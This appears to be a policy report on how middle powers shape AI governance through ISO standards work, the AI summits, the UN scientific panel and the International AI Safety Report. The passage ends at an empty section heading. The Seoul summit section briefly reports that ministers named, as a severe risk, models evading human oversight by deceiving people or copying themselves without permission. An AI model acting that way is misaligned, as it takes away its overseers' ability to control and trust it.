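The wealthy countries' advantage has hardly changed. OECD members held 84 per cent of ISO leadership posts in 2023, while non-OECD countries other than China held 4.5 per cent, about the same as ten years earlier. The term "middle power" therefore covers countries in two very different positions in standards work. Germany and Japan are leading powers in this field, whereas Kenya and Singapore held three posts each in 2023.

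High totals do not automatically carry over to AI either. Germany and South Korea had both previously provided convenors or co-convenors for SC 42, but neither had one in November 2024.

### National seats and company employees

Data on leadership posts cannot show whether a country used them to change a standard. ISO and IEC do not publish who proposed each clause or how countries voted, though the United States Studies Centre recommends that they do.

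The national labels can also mislead, because many of the experts work for companies, which often pay for their time and travel. The Centre gives the example of an American company with specialists in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, which could support experts in all five countries' delegations. Even if each expert were excellent and honest, the company would have several chances to make its case, and the official figures would show participation by five countries.

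The Centre could not measure how often this happens, because nobody publishes figures on participation by employer. The possibility is a serious problem for any claim about middle-power influence in AI, since the largest AI companies are American and have offices in many of these countries. A convenorship held by a British expert may reflect the work of BSI, the interests of the expert's employer, or the expert's own reputation. Publishing every expert's employer and funder would be a cheap way to find out more.

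When Huawei and other Chinese firms began taking part in standards bodies, they hired experienced Western specialists to represent them.

Experts in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, also join through national delegations, so a multinational with staff in several European countries could have employees in several delegations. A company that helps write a standard it later follows to show compliance with the AI Act has more to gain than it would from a purely voluntary document.

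JTC 21 also matters to countries outside Europe. SC 42 sent a representative to it in 2021 and set up a group in 2022 to look for projects the two committees could develop together. They can do so under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN share work. Japan or Canada can draft and vote on a text in SC 42, but if a text starts in JTC 21, the Europeans may have settled the main points before anyone else has a formal say.

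Some evidence suggests that ISO and IEC resist capture. In a study commissioned by the American government, American companies said in 2022 that the two organisations' rules were robust and that growing Chinese participation had brought little extra influence. They were more worried about the International Telecommunication Union, where companies can be members and many standards pass without a formal vote. Chinese companies' share of the annual contributions to its standards rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021, and participants complained of many weak proposals. Because the study surveyed American companies, it is unlikely to reveal much about excessive American influence.

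### The cost of taking part

ISO held 7,879 technical meetings in 2023, or about 43 on an average working day. A country has to choose a few committees and then keep people in them for years. About 89 per cent of the meetings allowed people to join online, which saves on flights, but engineers still have to take time from other work to attend.

Even rich countries rely on goodwill to staff their standards work. Standards Australia, a non-governmental body, coordinates more than 5,000 experts, most of whom depend on an employer or nominating organisation for financial support. This arrangement suits large companies, while a university researcher or consumer group may have more to contribute to a safety standard but be unable to spend three years on it.

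Language is another barrier. The official languages of ISO and IEC are English, French and Russian, and a committee can spend a long time on the difference between two similar verbs. A participant who understands the discussion may not be able to respond quickly enough to influence it. The United States Studies Centre suggests live machine translation, which is now good enough to help, although experts would still have to agree on the exact wording of the official text.

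The effect of these costs is clearest in the IEC, where the average non-OECD country, excluding China, participated in less than 2 per cent of committees in 2024.

### Are ISO standards too slow for frontier AI?

The default periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks: 12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and six for the final vote. A committee can shorten the proposal period to eight weeks, skip the committee draft stage and sometimes skip the final vote, which leaves 20 weeks. These totals don't include drafting time. Under the new rules, ISO and IEC cancel any project that has not reached the final voting stage after 36 months, though it can be extended once by up to a year.

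SC 42's history shows how much can change in that time. It began work on its AI terminology standard in 2018, published it in 2022, and was starting on an amendment to add generative AI in October 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, took about three years. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-3 when the committee approved that project in 2020 and GPT-4 when the standard appeared in late 2023.

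SC 42's subject matter is also a poor fit for frontier safety. The committee has covered bias, robustness, data quality, human oversight and the functional safety of machines that contain AI. The published highlights of its meetings between 2018 and 2023 list no project on whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. A developer whose management system is certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could still release a model with dangerous abilities if its managers had followed the required process and accepted the risk.

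Slowness is less of a problem for rules that can outlast several generations of models, such as requirements to name the person responsible for a release, keep test records or investigate incidents. Lists of benchmark questions don't last that long, so it would make sense for safety institutes to publish test methods quickly and for SC 42 to take up the parts that have stopped changing.

The Directives help somewhat by letting a committee publish a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing. This document may contain requirements but skips the enquiry vote. ISO and IEC also don't count the time laboratories spend comparing results towards a project's 36-month limit. The network's joint tests are much like these comparisons, so a project to write a standard on model evaluation could include a similar exercise without that time being counted.

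### Three ways in for a safety institute

A safety institute can work through its country's national standards body, supplying experts to working groups and technical comments for the country's vote. The United States already has a similar arrangement, since staff from NIST, which houses the American safety centre, take part in work that ANSI coordinates. A middle power could copy it without any change to ISO's rules. This would give its institute access to a vote and its standards body evidence from real tests, though the institute would have to share decisions about the national position with domestic companies and universities.

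**Joining as a partner.** The Directives require liaison organisations to be multinational, so a national institute could not apply alone, but the network might. Category A status would let it propose projects and appoint experts. To qualify, it would need to be a legal entity with membership open to countries worldwide or across a broad region, but the network has been selective about its members. Category C has easier conditions and would let the network help with drafting in a single working group, though not lead it. Either status would need approval from two-thirds of SC 42's participating members voting, and neither would give the network a vote. Its members would also need to agree on what to say, so it would be a poor channel for a country that disagreed with the American or British institute.

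Institutes can publish their own guidance and let a national body submit it as the draft of a new standard. The 2026 Directives also contain a process for adopting existing documents, open to committees, liaison organisations and recognised submitters. The institutes would have settled most of the content before the ISO debate began, which appeals to them but may annoy other participants. China, which is outside the network, would have good reason to object to a finished text that it had no part in writing.

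The national body is the best place for most middle powers to start, because it casts the country's vote. An institute could begin by lending one specialist to the national committee that follows SC 42.

### Training the newcomers

Countries with little experience of standards work need training before they can make much use of any of these routes. Australia has paid for some of it in its region. The Australian foreign ministry sponsored a two-year project, due to finish in June 2025, in which Standards Australia worked with seven Southeast Asian countries on standards for critical and emerging technologies. A related scheme has offered fellowships to people working on digital trade since 2023. The United States Studies Centre wants Australia to make the support permanent and add staff exchanges between standards bodies.

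Long-term support seems wise, since many standards take longer to develop than a two-year project lasts. A trainee who learns the procedure in the first year may still be waiting for the enquiry vote when the funding stops. Trainees also need a salary that covers their time on standards work. Someone in Cambodia or Vietnam who fully understands the Directives will not join a working group if their employer refuses to release them.

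Australia has its own reasons to offer this training. Its government says it wants international standards to reflect Australian values and expertise, and every national body it helps has a vote equal to Germany's. The newcomers may use those votes against Australian proposals. A fair measure of the training would be how many of the seven countries later name experts to SC 42 and submit comments that change a draft.

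## What have middle powers obtained at the AI summits?

A summit can produce an agreed text much faster than SC 42 can. Britain published its objectives for the first AI summit on 4 September 2023, and 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a declaration by 1 November. A summit's host also chooses the subject and the guests, which no single country can do in a standards committee. But summit declarations are not binding, so the best evidence of a host's influence is what governments and companies did afterwards.

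### Bletchley Park and Seoul

At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Britain wanted other governments to accept that the most capable models carried distinct risks, and to agree on ways to study and test for them. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain had published a discussion paper on these risks the week before. Its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute, also gave demonstrations, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

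The United States and China both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Britain also had to accommodate other priorities. The declaration covers bias, privacy and the digital divide, and leaves each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances.

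Participants postponed the most demanding proposals. Some wanted to give companies' voluntary commitments legal force, to presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or to let governments test models early in their training. The chair's summary lists these as subjects for the summits in South Korea and France.

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the main AI companies, with China absent. The participants, named in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), agreed on a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. Much of what was promised at Bletchley has happened. Britain opened its institute, the United States announced one at the same summit, and an interim version of the scientific report that participants had commissioned from Yoshua Bengio came out before the Seoul summit. Developers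 have also given the British institute early access to models, though only voluntarily.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024 and made innovation and inclusivity equal goals alongside safety. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers also encouraged the use of low-power AI chips, which the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, mentioned again in his closing remarks. South Korea has a large chip industry, so it probably proposed this clause, although no published draft shows who did.

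The Seoul text is more specific about safety than the Bletchley one. Ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

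Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Mexico and New Zealand were new to the list, while Brazil, China and Ireland had dropped off it. China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign, The Independent reported. The organisers had invited China only to that meeting, not to the leaders' session the day before, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

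Of the promises made at the Seoul summit, those about institutions were kept best. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* notes that South Korea pledged to create a safety institute. South Korea opened it that year, and the network of institutes began work within six months. Among other commitments, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft did so in the final weeks, while some others missed the deadline.

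Governments did not agree on their own thresholds. The computing thresholds that the European Union and California have since applied do not correspond to particular dangerous abilities.

### Paris and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it jointly with India. France wanted safety to be one subject among several, including investment, AI in the public interest and the technology's environmental impact. About 60 countries and international organisations, including China, endorsed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. They commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul but set no thresholds for severe risk.

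The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against heavy regulation in his speech. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, described the summit as adapting to "post-election political realities", with little appetite left for significant regulation.

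India's summit, in February 2026, had the widest support. Its organisers wanted a consensus on developing AI inclusively and responsibly (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*, 2026). The Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the summit's declaration (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The total later reached 91 (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The signatories included the United States, China and Britain (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

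The declaration won such wide support partly because it requires little of its signatories. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes voluntary principles under seven pillars, or "chakras", one of which is secure and trusted AI. The signatories also stressed respect for national sovereignty, which suits governments that do not want outsiders inspecting their companies. Officials and campaigners discussed safety in more detail, including how governments could coordinate, at a separate event in New Delhi run by AI Safety Connect, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

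India did better on investment. NewsX (2026) reported that Vaishnaw put the infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that many people had hoped the summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, and that some of those people left with mixed feelings.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Safety in the text | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
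| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Possible catastrophic harm from frontier models | Two national institutes, a scientific report, voluntary testing |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Severe risks from weapons and from loss of oversight | The network of institutes and company frameworks, but no shared thresholds |
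| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed | One priority among several | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | One of seven voluntary pillars | Investment pledges; India stayed outside the network |

### Does hosting give a country influence?

Hosts clearly influence the summit agenda. The focus moved from frontier risks to innovation, then to investment and public-interest AI, and then to sharing the benefits of AI. Each change matched the new host's stated priorities, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

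There is less evidence that hosting changes what happens after the meeting. Britain is the strongest example, and it was the only host with an experienced technical team. Its taskforce could show ministers what models did, and after the summit the staff had a permanent institute where they could continue the work. The other three hosts had a new institute or none, and relied much more on diplomacy. The safety passages in the French and Indian texts led to less technical work than those in the earlier texts.

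Four summits are too few to prove that the institutes explain the different outcomes. Britain hosted the first summit, when the subject was new and the American government was sympathetic enough to set up its own institute. By the Paris summit, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, and the French government would have had to deal with Vice President JD Vance even if it had had a large laboratory.

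Choosing the agenda as host and having Washington's support seem to have mattered more than technical capacity in shaping the summit declarations for Britain. The British government obtained a text it liked at Bletchley in November 2023 but rejected the one in Paris in February 2025, even though its AI safety institute was larger and better known by then.

Institutional capacity was more useful for putting vague summit language into practice. The Seoul ministers said that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. Singapore, which had not hosted any of the summits, led the network's ten-language test the following February and so had a large say in how that statement was applied. South Korea, the Seoul host, also took part, but Singapore's institute gained more in reputation from the clause than the host did.

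Each host also passes the agenda to a successor with different interests. Britain could ask participants to return to compulsory testing at later summits but could not make France put it on the programme. The series has no permanent secretariat to track unfinished promises, which is one reason the Seoul thresholds could disappear without any government having to explain why.

### The summits on military AI

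The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) nine months before Bletchley. It is a useful comparison because foreign and defence ministries run it without support from a testing institute.

| Summit | Countries attending | Countries endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
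| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 | No | No |

The Hague meeting produced a modest, legally non-binding "call to action", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul meeting with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the meeting's blueprint covered international law, human oversight and risk assessment, and stated that humans should make the key decisions about using nuclear weapons.

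China and about 30 other countries declined to endorse the blueprint on military AI at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to Fox News (2024). *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024) notes that India and Israel were among them, and that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told reporters that "we will never have the whole world on board". At the later summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States also declined to endorse the declaration.

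Middle powers made military AI a subject of negotiation. The Netherlands and South Korea also took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted their resolution in December 2024. This probably would not have happened so soon without them. Middle powers have been much less successful at keeping the two largest military powers in the process. More detailed texts may have discouraged some governments, but the change of government in Washington is at least as likely to explain the American withdrawal.

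Without the great powers, a declaration on military AI is still worth more than one on frontier models would be. The Netherlands, South Korea and Britain have armed forces, so they can apply the principles to their own operations and write them into contracts for new weapons. They can't do the same with a model that an American company trains in the United States. In a teaching note, the Royal Australian Air Force says middle powers face "a strategic choice" now that the United States and China are less engaged. They can agree on detailed rules among themselves or weaken the text in the hope of bringing the two countries back.

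### A smaller table

Some critics think the AI summits have outlived their original purpose. Just before the New Delhi meeting, Leicht argued in *What AI Summits Are For* that the United States and China would govern the technology themselves and resist outside attempts to control it. Leicht also argued that AI had spread into so many areas of politics that a single-issue summit no longer had an obvious mandate, and proposed using the meetings to help governments with their national strategies by sharing information and making deals about trade and access.

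New Delhi fitted that prediction quite well, with its large investments and voluntary principles. But Leicht's argument is about the present political climate, and the first two summits show that such meetings can lead to lasting technical work when the American government is willing. If the climate changes again, an existing forum would be useful. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that a crisis could bring about the coordination that ordinary diplomacy has not, and recommends ways to prepare for one.

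Another reform would give the leading AI countries a smaller track of their own alongside a broad summit. The series has already tried something similar. The testing session at Bletchley and the leaders' session at Seoul had the same members, ten countries and the European Union, as the list in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) confirms. Most of these governments later founded the network of safety institutes, so most of the lasting work came out of the smaller meetings.

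Deciding who would belong to the track is difficult. If members had to have a frontier developer, only the United States and China would qualify, and middle powers would lose access to the only part of the summit where much gets decided. If members had to be able to test models, Britain, Japan and Singapore would qualify. Membership in the old group, as in the network, seems to have depended on political trust, which kept China out of discussions about risks that Chinese models also pose.

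Excluded countries would object under any of these criteria. People in Nigeria and Brazil use the same models and would suffer from the same failures, and Pakistan's warning at the UN about "gatekeeping" shows how outsiders would see a closed group. A sensible compromise would be to choose the small group by technical ability, publish its agenda and drafts, and require it to answer comments from the full summit before adopting anything.

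Such a group would need to include China for practical reasons. China's absence from the Bletchley testing session did little harm in 2023, when American companies had most of the models worth testing. But an agreement on frontier models would now have an obvious gap if it left out the second-largest producer.

### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's two priorities are to use AI to drive innovation and social progress, and to develop and use it responsibly. It expects to spend about six million francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), and says sponsors will have no influence. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of carrying out the plans. Her experience in getting many governments to pay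 for shared science may help if Switzerland wants the summit to produce something lasting.

Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN in September that he would use the presidency to seek common principles and standards for AI, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported. Stanciuc wrote in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

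On 30 November Burnham gave the proposed agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and set out four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
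- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute has a large part in this plan. Burnham asked it to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believed, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's Miami summit. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and the companies. The latest Budget adds £500 million for testing frontier models and cyber defence, though that sum must also cover protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

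This is the closest any host has come to letting a technical institute decide the content of a summit agreement. It will also produce better evidence than Bletchley did. If the institute publishes its standards before negotiations begin, outsiders can compare them with the final text, see which governments objected and check whether any developer changed its practice.

The G20 is a difficult place to try the compact. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September members backed the American preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, although they still disagreed about oversight and safety. Britain could design the compact to fit this preference by having existing agencies and institutes carry out independent checks. Compulsory checks would be much harder to reconcile with the American position.

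*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to secure guardrails against loss of control over AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes, however, that the G20 adopted its Johannesburg declaration without American support. Britain could do the same with the compact, but the compact would then lack the backing of the government with the most direct power over the leading developers.

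Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate. Britain initially stayed out of the September appeal for mandatory testing, which may have made it easier to talk to Washington. But as a broker it also has to keep the goodwill of the countries that signed. A weak compact would disappoint them, and Britain needs their support most if the United States rejects it.

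The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. Britain will set out its full G20 priorities only after the Miami summit, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. Other members may reasonably ask why they should promise independent checks on developers when Britain's own institute still depends on the companies' consent.

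## Do countries represented by experts fare worse than those represented by institutions?

Few governments will have an institution like Britain's AI Security Institute to support them at the 2027 summits. Many more have a scientist of their nationality on the UN's scientific panel or the International AI Safety Report, the two international bodies that assess the evidence on AI. These scientists may change how governments understand a risk, but unlike diplomats or institute delegates, they usually cannot commit their country to anything.

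### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel does not cover military AI.

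An open call followed in September, and candidates had until 31 October to submit a form and a CV of up to three pages. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked for applications in English. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended a single list of 40 names to the General Assembly.

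Governments had some say at this stage, because the resolution required the secretary-general to give "due consideration" to their nominations. At least one government may also have helped decide who could apply. The University of Jijel's *Call for applications* (2025) shows that Algeria's higher education ministry wanted to approve candidates before they applied to the UN, and limited how many each group of universities could put forward.

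The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American representative had requested a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

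The other 72 member states did not vote. Small island states and smaller African countries were absent especially often, and Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* suggests that such absences often signal quiet dissatisfaction. Understaffing is at least as likely an explanation, since a mission with only a few diplomats cannot attend every meeting. Some countries may also have lost their vote by falling behind on their UN contributions.

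### Who the forty members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one nationality for each person. It lists 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

| Region | Members | Nationalities |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Asia and the Middle East | 12 | China (2), India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
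| Europe | 12 | Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany (2), Italy, Latvia, Poland, Russia, Spain, United Kingdom |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| North America | 3 | Canada, United States (2) |
| Oceania | 1 | Australia |

Most members are academics. The next table counts each person once, by what appears to be their main job. The official list gives no employer for Haitao Song, one of the Chinese members, but *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) places him at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

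| Main employer | Members |
|---|---|
| University | 27 |
| Company | 7 |
| State-backed research body or programme | 3 |
| Non-profit organisation or news outlet | 2 |
| Not given | 1 |

Four of the seven company employees work for large American technology firms: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Nobody on the list works for a safety institute or a national standards body. The closest is probably Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national programme, leads development of a language model for Southeast Asia.

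In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) counted members by where they work and found nine in the United States and four in Britain. By this count, African representation drops from eight members to three. The Senegalese member works at Princeton, the Egyptian at ETH Zurich, the Burkinabe at the University of Luxembourg and the Nigerian at Dalhousie University in Canada. Of the three still in Africa, two work at the universities of Pretoria and Makerere, and the third runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

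The United States voted against the panel, yet nearly a quarter of the panel's members work there. An expert's nationality or workplace is therefore a poor guide to what that country's government wants.

### Authors and advisers of the safety report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and gives governments a more direct role. Participants at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed in different roles.

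Independent experts, led by Bengio as chair, wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and did not represent governments. Thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD each named an adviser to comment on the text. The report gave the experts full discretion over the content, so an adviser could argue against a passage but could not have it removed.

Governments appointed different kinds of people to these places. Singapore named Denise Wong, a senior official at its digital regulator, who could take what she learned directly to the people writing Singapore's rules. India named Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras who has since joined the UN panel. Canada named its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. An official and a professor may comment equally well on a draft, but the official's ministry is more likely to act on the finished report.

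Britain had further opportunities to shape the report because it hosted the summit that commissioned it, and its safety institute supplied the secretariat that organised the work. The UK government also published the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. None of this gave Britain control over the findings, but a secretariat helps manage deadlines, meetings and comments. A list of authors and advisers doesn't show how much an institution can contribute in this way.

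### People without their institutions

Envoy criticizes the UN's AI panel for including people while leaving out their countries' institutions. While working at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the author saw officials from developing countries help govern technologies that few specialists in their home countries could work on. According to the article, more than two thirds of the panel's members come from the Global North or have a second nationality from a country there.

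The official list does not confirm that figure. Europe, North America, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore account for 20 of the 40 members, even counting Russia as part of Europe. To exceed two thirds, at least seven of the other 20 would need a second nationality from one of these countries. Maria Ressa, the Philippine co-chair, is a dual citizen, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026). There may well be six more, but the UN does not publish second nationalities.

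The point about institutions is better supported. Five of the eight African members work outside Africa, and what they learn on the panel will not automatically reach a ministry or university at home. Kherroubi Garcia reasonably adds that people do not stop being Senegalese or Nigerian when they move, and that experience of two countries can improve their science. Some also keep strong professional ties to home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the member from Burkina Faso, co-founded an AI centre at a university there. This helps the panel and the university, but the government may still have nobody whose job is to use the panel's findings.

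The main defence of having experts serve in a personal capacity is that it protects the science. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains that members take no instructions from governments. An Iranian scientist at an American university can therefore work with American and Israeli colleagues without anyone mistaking her views for Iran's.

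According to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, many developing countries asked during negotiations for a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Countries in the Global North strongly opposed any such channel. Oweke had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

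The usual model for closer government involvement is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment. A full cycle takes six or seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a middle option for the UN, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts.

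A channel for governments to comment on drafts might not have helped the countries that wanted it most, because a ministry needs staff with the expertise and time to comment usefully on a technical document. Britain or Japan could send pages of detailed comments, while a small ministry might send none. On the present panel, the Ugandan member has the same formal standing as the two Americans, regardless of their governments' resources. Having members serve in a personal capacity therefore offers some protection against inequality between states as well as against political pressure.

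*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) points out that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not published the amounts or conditions of their funding. Nor had it published members' declarations of interests or explained how it settles disagreements. The paper does not claim that anyone has captured the panel, but it recommends pooled funding, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and published records of how the panel reaches its conclusions.

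If the panel published its drafts and the comments on them, readers could also see whether an argument from the Brazilian or Indian member had changed a finding. At present the report presents a broad consensus without showing who proposed what.

A government can shape a body of independent experts without using its own expert. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the panel's founding resolution, and Spain also offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting and helped pay for its work. Spain's diplomacy and support probably affected the panel more than its one member, Román Orús, could alone. Costa Rica has no panellist, despite its role in the negotiations.

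### Have governments used the findings?

Governments have discussed the UN panel's preliminary report, but it is too early to expect much more. The panel first met in March 2026 and published the report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

Delegates at the Global Dialogue in Geneva discussed the preliminary report less than a week after its publication. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker repeated the panel's conclusion that closing the gaps would require sustained investment in member states' capacity. The co-chairs' summary noted calls for more computing power, data, skills and institutional capacity.

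The panel probably did not put capacity-building on the agenda, because governments had already ranked it first in the consultations before the meeting and China had urged the panel in February to treat it as a core issue. A scientific report can still make an existing demand harder to dismiss, especially when donors are deciding what to fund.

The safety report has a longer record, but its effect is also hard to isolate. Its interim edition appeared days before the Seoul summit and may have helped ministers there agree on how to describe severe risks. However, Britain's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit had already covered much of the same material.

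Both documents are also available to governments that had no part in writing them. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper from the South Centre in Geneva, mainly recommends work on questions that matter to developing countries. The panel could, for instance, estimate how much value AI companies extract from these countries' data, examine access to frontier models, and map the many forums where rules are made. Developing countries could then use the findings in their own policies. A free and reliable assessment is most useful to a government that cannot produce one itself, but its officials still have to turn the assessment into a law, a budget or a negotiating position.

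### Ten countries compared

The next table covers ten middle powers, chosen because they combine institutions and experts in different ways. The SC 42 column shows posts rather than membership, because a participating member may do a great deal of drafting or almost none.

| Country | National institute for testing AI | Seat in the network | Recorded post in SC 42 | AI summit hosted | UN panellists | Adviser to the 2025 safety report |
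|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2024 | Yes | No convenor in 2024 | No | 1 | Yes |
| South Korea | 2024 | Yes | Former convenor | Seoul, 2024 | 1 | Yes |
| Canada | 2024 | Yes | Convenor in 2024 | No | 1, a co-chair | Yes |
| Germany | None when the network began | Through the EU | Former convenor, project editors | No | 2 | Yes |
| India | 2025 | No | Project editor | New Delhi, 2026 | 1 | Yes |
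| Brazil | None | No | No convenor in 2024 | No | 1 | Yes |
| Kenya | None | Yes | No convenor in 2024 | No | None | Yes |
| Nigeria | None | No | No convenor in 2024 | No | 1, works in Canada | Yes |
| Chile | None | No | No convenor in 2024 | No | 1 | Yes |
| Taiwan | 2023, an evaluation centre | No | Not a member of ISO | No | None | No |

Experts are the most evenly distributed form of representation. Nine of the ten countries named an adviser to the safety report, and eight have at least one national on the UN panel. Because almost every country has experts, their presence cannot explain why some countries achieved more than others. The useful comparison is between countries that have only experts and those that also have an institution working in the same field.

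### Kenya and Nigeria

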